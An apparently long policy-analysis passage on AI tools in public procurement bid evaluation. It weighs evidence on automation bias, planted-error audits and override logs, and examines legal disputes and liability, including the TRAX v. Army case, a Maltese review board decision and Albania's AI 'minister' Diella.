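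*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating tenders, grants and academic papers, built by scientists at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then displays both side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it shows the AI's justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant guideline. Reviewers can flag the AI's reasoning as wrong and explain why, and the tool logs what they do. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one simulated review of a research paper. They did not test whether reviewers who used it made better decisions, or whether they kept a correct score when the AI's score differed.

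There is some reason to doubt that officials would stick to their own scores after seeing the software's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, saw an AI's estimate and then estimated again. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made theirs more accurate, and time pressure appeared to strengthen the effect. With the same weights, an engineer who gave a lift company seven for maintenance and then saw the software's score of four would end up at about 5.6.

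Scoring first therefore works better if the first mark is hard to change. The authority could keep it unless the evaluator can point to something in the bid that she had missed. If she did change it, the authority would still have a record of her independent view. Zhu (2025), in *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, goes further, recommending that human and AI evaluation of documents such as tenders be kept entirely separate. But someone must then read every bid in full, so an authority that bought the software to avoid this reading will save little. That is no great loss for a hospital with five bids for a lift, but with 20,000 applications it might be reasonable to have people score first only on the criteria where the software is least stable.

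Evidence links also save time by letting an evaluator check a claim without searching the whole bid. Users like them too. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, tested a prototype for evaluating proposals with four evaluators, the evaluators considered the written rationale crucial. In the US, NASCIO's *GA Operational Efficiency* (2025), which describes Georgia's bid evaluation tool, lists auditors among those who need a clear trail from bid to decision. But approval from four users doesn't show that links catch errors, and physicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when they thought a source supported it.

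The software could reduce this danger by listing the files and pages it searched, especially when it found nothing. An engineer who saw "No night-shift cover found; annex C not read" would know to check annex C, but might not if shown a low mark with a genuine quotation. The evaluation form could also ask what evidence would change the mark. Research cited in *First Impressions* (2026) found that explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on AI, although the task was diabetes prediction, not bid evaluation.

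Withholding the overall ranking is probably the easiest of the six arrangements to adopt. The panel sees the software's comments on each criterion but no totals until it has signed its own marks, so it can't easily adjust those marks to produce the winner it wants. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the Ramat Gan experiment, in which evaluators' quality marks changed once they could see the prices. Much useful software doesn't need to rank bids. George Mason University suggests having AI sort each proposal's text by evaluation factor and compare documents from different bidders.

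Abu Dhabi divided the work differently when judging an award for government performance, though this was a prize rather than a purchase. According to The National's *AI given key role in choosing winners* (2026), more than 90 experts assessed 37 government bodies and 103 initiatives, while AI checked their assessments for inconsistencies and gaps. After a tender panel has finished marking, it could use similar software to flag cases such as two similar maintenance plans that received a four and an eight, and then discuss why the marks differ. Officials praised the Abu Dhabi system but gave the newspaper no measure of its effect. Evaluators might also start avoiding unusual marks if the software flags every one.

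Planted errors in the software's marks test whether evaluators are still paying attention. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Such tests become more necessary as software improves, because errors become rarer and people are bad at noticing rare things. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a bid is different from scanning an image, but a panel that has seen fifty correct marks in a row may well check the next one less carefully.

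If the authority planted errors in a live tender, it would have to keep a sealed list of them and correct them before anyone signed the marks. A losing bidder who learned that officials had falsified a report on its bid, even for an hour, could cite this in a protest. It is safer to use old bids, as a research trial would, and mix them into the evaluators' ordinary training.

Sampling looks for real errors among the marks that evaluators accepted, which an authority that reviews only overrides will never see. Someone who hasn't seen the earlier marks evaluates a random selection again. If a share q of accepted marks is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

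(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If 2 per cent of marks are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong mark. If the DTA's person and software agreed on 84 per cent of 6,448 applications, about 5,400 would need no second reader. Checking 150 of those would cover less than 3 per cent of them, which is little work for such a large scheme. A city with five bids gains little from sampling and could have a second person read them all. The second reader can also be wrong, so a difference between the marks should lead to a discussion before anyone counts it as an error.

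An override log is most useful if it records the evaluator's first mark, the software's mark, the final mark and the criterion. If evaluators raise the software's maintenance mark in 40 bids out of 100, nearly always after finding something in an annex, the software is probably failing to read annexes and its supplier should fix it. Sorting the log by official can reveal someone who corrects marks only when this helps the company that holds the current contract. But many officials will override too few marks in a year to show a reliable pattern, and staff who expect the log to be used against them will learn to agree with the software. An authority can reduce this fear by using the log mainly to correct the software, and by investigating an official only when there is other evidence against her.

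### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee such tools. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool seem acceptable without correcting it, and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

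Suppose a city wants to buy a model that often misses annexes, and a councillor objects. The city replies that the evaluation panel can change any mark, so the councillor is satisfied and the city buys the model. But the panel is busy and changes few marks. The panel's power to change marks has removed an objection that might have stopped the purchase, without making the model any better.

Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Zhu is much keener on automation but also criticises human review that exists on paper and has never been tested for effectiveness. He also cites work by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, whose 2024 review of 106 experiments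 found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The DTA tested its tool before using it, which many agencies don't do. But the reported figures measure how often the software agrees with people, not how often an evaluator notices that the software is wrong. Green's objection depends on how often evaluators notice.

One answer to Green is that people sometimes notice the system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The fault amounted to an accidental test with planted errors, carried out on real cases. Staff could compare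 the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. Evaluators can compare a mark with the bid in the same way, if they have time to read it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people in automated processes do more than correct errors. They can also explain a decision, treat the people affected with respect or slow the process when necessary. An official who can explain to a losing firm why it lost is worth keeping even if she catches few of the software's mistakes. But that doesn't help a city that justified buying the software by promising that she would catch them.

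Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible and wants institutions designed to allow for this, for example by having several people decide together. He also distinguishes people who help make a decision from those who only correct one. The DTA's evaluator is in the first group, because the application can't proceed without her rating. Green's objection applies much more strongly to an official who is given a finished ranking to sign.

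What the software would replace also matters. The DTA's human raters differed by more than a point in 19 per cent of cases, and the agency relied on them without first requiring proof that their scoring worked. Zhu suggests that where no correct answers exist, an authority should ask whether the new process is riskier than the old one, using measures such as consistency and bias. This seems fairer than demanding perfection from the software alone, though the always-3 program would score well on consistency.

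An authority could meet a good part of Green's demand by deciding, before it buys a tool, how many planted errors its evaluators must catch, and by no longer using the tool on any criterion where they catch fewer. The test would have to be fairly large. If evaluators caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate would be 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. A small city would have to pool its results with those of other buyers of the same software.

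## Who answers for an award that rested on software?

Even a panel that catches most planted errors will sometimes miss a real one, and the contract may then go to the wrong firm. The losing bidder can challenge the award, auditors can investigate the officials who made it, and the authority can try to recover its losses from the software supplier. Bidders have got furthest so far. In a dispute over a US Army contract, a court examined what an AI tool had produced and who had read it.

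### An error at White Sands

The Army received three proposals for a contract to support weapons tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico for up to five and a half years. Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, won, and TRAX protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the Army's findings on both companies' proposals.

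| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
| Evaluated price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The source selection authority decided that Southwest Range's technical advantages justified paying $29.4 million more. The solicitation allowed this because it made the non-price factors combined significantly more important than price.

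The evaluators assigned TRAX a weakness for planning to reorganise the existing workforce by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness in error.

GAO still denied the protest on 14 May 2026. A protester has to show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The source selection authority had listed the weakness when he compared the bids, but his explanation of why Southwest Range was better concentrated on that firm's strengths and did not mention the weakness. The weakness also came under continuity of operations, which the solicitation made significantly less important than management and staffing. GAO concluded that the error had done TRAX no competitive harm.

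That is a fair reading of what the official wrote, but the weakness may still have influenced him. In Ramat Gan, seeing the price changed evaluators' quality marks, although they were not supposed to consider it. Under GAO's approach, the less an official writes about a false finding, the easier it is for the agency to call the finding harmless.

Another of TRAX's complaints shows that a strange finding is not necessarily wrong. The Army had praised Southwest Range for proposing to keep all the existing staff, but TRAX pointed to a figure of 97 per cent in Southwest Range's proposal. GAO checked the context and found that the figure described the start of the previous contract, in December 2019, so the Army had read the proposal correctly.

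### What the court learned about the AI reports

GAO's decision does not mention AI. TRAX then took the dispute to the US Court of Federal Claims, alleging in a complaint filed in late July that the mistaken weakness was "a classic AI hallucination". According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026), the Army said that the source selection authority had not used AI, but TRAX said the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board had. TRAX argued that this mattered because the source selection authority had simply adopted the board's findings, and the record did not show whether a person or a tool had produced them.

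Those were allegations. Language models do make up references to a document, but a tired evaluator could make the same mistake by confusing two sections of a proposal.

The court's ruling, reissued publicly on 22 September 2026, established more of the facts. According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, the Army had asked an analyst to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK for use in future source selections, and the analyst ran it on the three proposals in the live competition. The government at first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the resulting reports and found it unusable. Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

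The government argued that the reports should stay out of the official record because nobody had used them to make the decision. The court disagreed because the reports assessed the actual proposals, the analyst had probably produced them before the board finished its work, and officials had received them. The board had considered the output, even if it thought the output was worthless.

Once the reports were in the record, the court could compare them with the Army's own evaluation. Several passages in the evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical to the AI's text. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range overlapped very little with the AI's text, however, and TRAX could not show that the AI had caused any error in the findings it challenged. The court refused to give those findings less deference merely because AI might have played a part. It said that "more is needed" to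 establish improper reliance, in a passage quoted by National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*, and TRAX lost.

TRAX therefore proved that officials had received AI evaluations of the bids, but not that these had affected the award. The strongest evidence of copying concerned a firm that was not a party to the case and probably didn't know the report existed. The copied passages don't prove that nobody checked them, since an evaluator might have read the proposal, agreed with the AI and copied its wording. But they show that the government's first account, which described an unused test, was incomplete.

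The dispute over that account continued on 5 October, when the court asked for more information about the government's declarations. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not be sanctioned for factual misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. This is almost certainly the same case. An order to explain is not yet a sanction, and government lawyers usually depend on what officials tell them. If the officials defending an award don't know which of their colleagues opened an AI report, their lawyers can easily mislead a court without meaning to.

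### Why the next bidder may never find out

Salient CRGT made a similar allegation before TRAX did. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, it claimed in a protest that part of the Defense Department had used AI instead of staff to evaluate bids. GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026, so nobody ruled on whether it was true. GAO usually considers an argument abandoned when a protester does not answer the agency's response to it, and a bidder that only suspects AI was used may have little evidence to offer in reply.

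TRAX at least had reports to ask for. If an evaluator pastes a proposal into a chatbot and doesn't save the reply, there may be nothing to put in the record, and her colleagues may not know she used it. National Law Review points out that the ruling does not require agencies to preserve every AI analysis. Saving AI outputs therefore creates evidence that a bidder can use against the agency, and deleting them may make the agency harder to challenge. The judge in *EnergySolutions* noticed a similar temptation with evaluators' notes.

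Existing disclosure rules don't solve this. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to identify "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects, and to take minimum precautions with it. David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, raised the concern in a Washington Technology op-ed that few civilian agencies report bid evaluation tools in this category. An agency might argue that a tool that only assists its evaluators isn't a principal basis for a decision, but a losing bidder wants to find out whether the evaluators merely consulted the tool or copied from it.

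Alan Chvotkin, another procurement lawyer, wants agencies to state in the solicitation whether they will use AI and at which stage. He distinguishes checking that a proposal is complete from evaluating its merits. That seems right, because bidders have much more reason to worry about evaluation. In late October 2026, Federal News Network reported that industry and legal experts were urging the FAR Council, which oversees the federal acquisition rules, to set standards for AI in procurement. The timing is good, because the government is already rewriting those rules.

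Disclosure in the solicitation would be a modest improvement. The Defense Department has already said in several solicitations that AI may assist with evaluation, but a bidder can't tell from that whether AI suggested a particular weakness in its bid. Requiring agencies to save every AI assessment of a bid, with the names of those who received it, would be more useful. In the TRAX case, those records would have shown at the start what the government needed several declarations to explain. The requirement would add some work to every tender, so it would make sense to exempt tools that only check formatting or look for missing forms.

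Even without a new rule, agencies have to justify their awards. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that an award will look arbitrary if the agency hasn't properly documented how a person reviewed the AI's output. He said this before the September ruling, and his view now looks optimistic for bidders. The court did not presume that an evaluation was defective just because evaluators had received AI reports.

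### Questions that Malta's evaluators had to answer

A review body can learn a lot by questioning the people who gave the marks, as a case in Malta shows. Malta's Court Services Agency received nine bids for a new court case-management system, estimated to cost €10 million. European Dynamics lost to the LexNova consortium and appealed. The Public Contracts Review Board's *Case 2229* (2026) records evaluators testifying under oath about individual marks, including one worth at most two points.

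European Dynamics received one point for innovation, for which it had written about seven pages on technologies such as AI and blockchain. A lawyer asked the chair of the evaluation committee what had been missing. She replied that she managed the process and couldn't answer a technical question, so the board suspended her testimony and called one of the evaluators, an IT executive in the justice ministry.

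The evaluator said that the seven pages contained only highlights, so the committee couldn't tell whether the technologies were feasible or ready. European Dynamics' lawyer pointed out that the committee had given a different reason in writing: the bidder had failed to demonstrate the readiness claimed in its bid. The committee had not criticised the level of detail. The evaluator had nothing to add to that, but maintained that both the written bid and the live demonstration were at fault.

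This answer could have caused the authority trouble, because the tender documents said that the demonstration would carry no marks for quality. The evaluator also did not know the suggested length for answers under another criterion until the board's chairman directed him to the page.

On 30 June 2026 the board nevertheless upheld the award to LexNova. It read the written reason as a criticism of the written bid and found no manifest error in the mark, which fell within the evaluators' technical discretion. It also rejected a complaint that LexNova had written about 4,900 and 5,200 words under two criteria, when the documents asked for approximately 1,000 to 2,000. Committee members testified that they had not counted words and had read each bid in full. The board decided that the range was only a guide because the documents set no penalty for exceeding it. European Dynamics succeeded only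 on part of a complaint about disclosure, and the board did not refund its €50,000 deposit.

None of the firm's eight grievances alleged that software had marked the bids. If software had marked them and the chair had approved the marks, she could truthfully have said that she couldn't explain the missing point, but there would have been no evaluator to call next. The software supplier could have sent an engineer to explain how the model worked in general, but he probably couldn't have said what more the bidder needed to write to earn the second point.

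The evaluator testified about eleven months after the committee had asked the firm to clarify parts of its bid, and the testimony left unclear whether the model had received anything from the demonstration. If the authority had kept the model's inputs, it could have shown whether this had happened and run the model again without that material.

The Maltese board deferred to the evaluators because they had technical knowledge and had seen both the written bid and the demonstration. TRAX used similar reasoning to argue against deference, telling the US court that judges defer to "agency judgments and discretion, not algorithms". The court's ruling leaves open how much deference a finding would deserve if a bidder proved that software had produced it and nobody had checked it.

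### Alerts that go to auditors

Auditors can start a review without a complaint from a bidder, and software can help them choose what to examine. Brazil's ALICE system analyses newly published tender documents for signs of trouble, such as a requirement that few firms could meet, and emails alerts to auditors. The office of the Comptroller General, which monitors the federal government from within, and the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits it from outside, both use ALICE. Bulgaria plans a system called ODIS that would also alert auditors.

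An auditor who receives an alert from ALICE may dismiss it or ask the buyer for an explanation. If the explanation isn't good enough, the Comptroller General's office can recommend that the buyer correct or cancel the tender, while the Court of Accounts can order the buyer to suspend it. The awarding official doesn't receive the alert, so she can't override it. She may not learn of it until an auditor writes to her, and she may never learn of it if the auditor dismisses it. The great advantage of such a system is that it can flag a bad requirement before bids arrive, when an authority can correct it much more easily than it could undo an award.

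But each alert also creates a record that someone could have acted on. In an invented example, auditors oversee 2,000 tenders, of which 100 have a serious fault. Software flags 80 of those 100 and 190 of the 1,900 sound tenders, for a total of 270 alerts. The auditors have time to examine 90 tenders. If they choose at random among the alerts, they will find about 27 faulty tenders, compared with four or five if they chose at random from all 2,000.

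The software has made the auditors about six times as effective, but they also received alerts about 53 faulty tenders and did nothing. If one of these tenders becomes a scandal, the unopened alert will look like negligence. An auditor worried about this might dismiss every alert with a standard note, or forward them all to the buyers to pass on the responsibility. It would be better for the audit body to decide which alerts staff must examine, and to accept responsibility for leaving the rest unexamined.

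### When officials have to pay

An official's decision can affect her own finances as well as her career. In Brazil, a 2018 law makes officials personally liable for their decisions and technical opinions only if they acted intentionally or made a gross error. It responded in part to complaints about a "blackout of pens", in which officials were too afraid of auditors to sign anything. In Italy, where people speak of a "fear of signing", a 2020 emergency decree temporarily made officials liable to the state for their actions only if they intended harm, but left them liable for gross negligence if they failed to act.

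Under Italy's 2023 procurement code, skipping the checks that a task normally requires is gross negligence. Officials who follow settled case law or the advice of a competent authority have a defence, but the code does not mention reliance on software. Article 30 requires only that someone be able to refute an automated result. A panel member who approves forty scores in ten minutes may therefore comply with that article and still risk having to repay part of the loss.

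What auditors check can influence how officials buy. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, in *Distortion by Audit* (2017), studied public bodies in Chile. Auditors there had more rules to check in an auction than in a direct purchase, so they could find more violations in auctions. After an audit, the bodies held fewer auctions and bought more from suppliers directly, although auctions are generally more open. If auditors review only the cases in which officials overrode software, officials could likewise learn to avoid overrides.

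Personal liability can also encourage officials to delay a decision. In the earlier model, an official suffers a loss of 4 in blame if she follows a wrong recommendation and 10 if she overrides a right one, and writing reasons for an override adds a loss of 2. Suppose she can also cancel the tender or send the report back, which brings a loss of 3 from complaints. She picks the option with the lowest expected loss, given the probability p that the software is wrong.

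| Personal fine | Follows if p is below | Delays if p is between | Overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 for wrongly overriding | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 for either mistake | 0.13 | 0.13 and 0.97 | 0.97 |

Fining only wrong overrides makes her even more reluctant to override. Fining wrong overrides and wrong acceptances equally seems fairer. It would lower her threshold for overriding from 0.86 to 0.59 if she had to decide immediately, but when she can delay, she does so unless she is nearly certain either way. The hospital then waits for its lifts, which mostly harms the patients. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is consistent with the complaints from Brazil and Italy.

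### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over the system. Her term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation that built it.

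One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it, and the operators thought the valve was closed. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although they had acted on what a poorly designed panel showed them.

An evaluator can easily end up in the same position. A city might give her a day to check 200 marks given by software, with no list of the files the software failed to read, and then discipline her for missing an annex. She is the easiest person to blame because she signed the report and the managers who set the deadline and chose the software did not. Green objects to relying on human oversight partly because it can shift blame in this way.

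But not every official who signs a bad award is a victim of this. If she had a week, had the annex open on her desk and had already heard from a colleague that the software often missed annexes, she had enough control to deserve much of the blame. An investigator should find out what she could see, how long she had, and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed. In Zhejiang, the department keeps records on experts who differ widely from the AI, and that would count in her favour.

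Experiments give mixed results on whether the public blames people in this way. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. If both did, they blamed the machine less. When a panel fails to correct a wrong mark, there are also two mistakes, so the finding supports Elish's concern.

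Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) studied a decision closer to an official's in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, which tested how much Americans blamed a judge who had agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. They had expected that following the advice might reduce blame and that rejecting it might increase blame. They found neither effect overall, and blame did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from other sources. The mock jurors, by contrast, had judged doctors less harshly for following an AI's advice to give standard care.

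All these studies used invented cases, and none was about procurement. An official is also more likely to fear an auditor or her own manager than a member of the public, and no experiment appears to have tested how auditors or managers assign blame.

### What the software supplier owes

A losing bidder normally has no contract with the company that made the software, so it makes its claim against the authority. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Stadt Graz v Strabag* (2010) that national law may not make damages for a breach of procurement rules conditional on fault. An authority therefore can't avoid liability by showing that its officials were careful and the mistake came from the software. In the United States, a losing bidder can recover only what it spent preparing its bid, which is one reason TRAX asked for a new evaluation.

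The authority's contract with the supplier mostly determines whether it can get any of its money back. In their standard terms, suppliers of commercial AI services tend to warn that outputs may be wrong, tell customers to check them, exclude claims for lost profits, and cap their own liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a city pays €40,000 a year for an evaluation tool, and a court orders it to pay a lift company €300,000 because the tool missed an annex. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the city recovers at most €40,000 and bears at least €260,000, even if it proves that the supplier broke the contract.

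The supplier can also use the instruction to check outputs to defeat the claim altogether, by arguing that the loss happened because the evaluator did not check them as the contract required. Authorities usually present human review as a protection for bidders, but in a software contract it can also protect the supplier.

New European rules on defective products will do little to change this. A directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a company can't use it to claim for a lost contract. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

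Some limit on liability is reasonable, because a supplier that charges €40,000 can't insure the result of every tender a city runs. Without a cap, prices would rise and small suppliers would probably leave the market first. An authority could instead ask for a higher cap on failures the supplier controls, such as changing the model during an evaluation or deleting records. It could also make part of the fee depend on how many planted errors the tool catches, which would be easier to measure than the harm from a wrong award.

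Access to records may matter more than money. The European Commission has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which cover record-keeping and audits but leave liability to the main contract. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but ordinary bid evaluation software seems to fall outside that category. Even if the rule applied, six months would be too short. In Malta, the committee asked European Dynamics for clarification in May 2025, and its members were still answering questions about their marks in June 2026.

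The EU's procurement directive makes authorities keep their documentation for at least three years, so they could require suppliers to do the same. A useful record would include the model version, the instructions, the files that the software read, the output and the names of the staff who opened it. The authority should hold its own copy, because a supplier can go out of business or refuse to cooperate. The contract should allow the authority to show the record to a court or review body.

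The British Post Office scandal shows the harm that can result when these records are hard to obtain. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, often showed false shortfalls at local branches. The people who ran the branches had to make up the difference, and courts convicted more than 900 of them, mostly after prosecutions by the Post Office. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but in later litigation the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it. The High Court found in 2019 that faults in the system could have caused the shortfalls. In 2024 Fujitsu acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute to compensation.

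The Post Office's Horizon system kept accounts rather than evaluating bids, and the branch managers who used it suffered far worse than a procurement official is likely to. But like such an official, they were the people closest to a system they could not inspect, and they had to answer for its mistakes.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as the minister responsible for public procurement. He said ministries would gradually hand over decisions on tenders to Diella, and that this would make the decisions entirely free of corruption. If this happened as described, there might be no official left to override the software.

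At the time, Diella was only a virtual assistant that Albania's national information agency had developed with Microsoft for the government's website. Since January 2025, it had helped people find services and obtain official documents, but that work did not show that it could judge the quality of a bid. For its new role, it had an avatar in traditional Albanian dress, which addressed parliament in a video. The government did not explain how Diella would evaluate bids, what people would check, or how it would stop someone from manipulating the system.

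Diella could not take legal responsibility either. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and the opposition argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional. The decree did not amend Albania's 2020 procurement law, under which contracting authorities award contracts and losing bidders can complain to a review commission. If Diella ranked the bids for a hospital's lifts and missed an annex to the losing firm's bid, the firm would still bring its complaint against the contracting authority, and an official there would have to explain the mark Diella gave.
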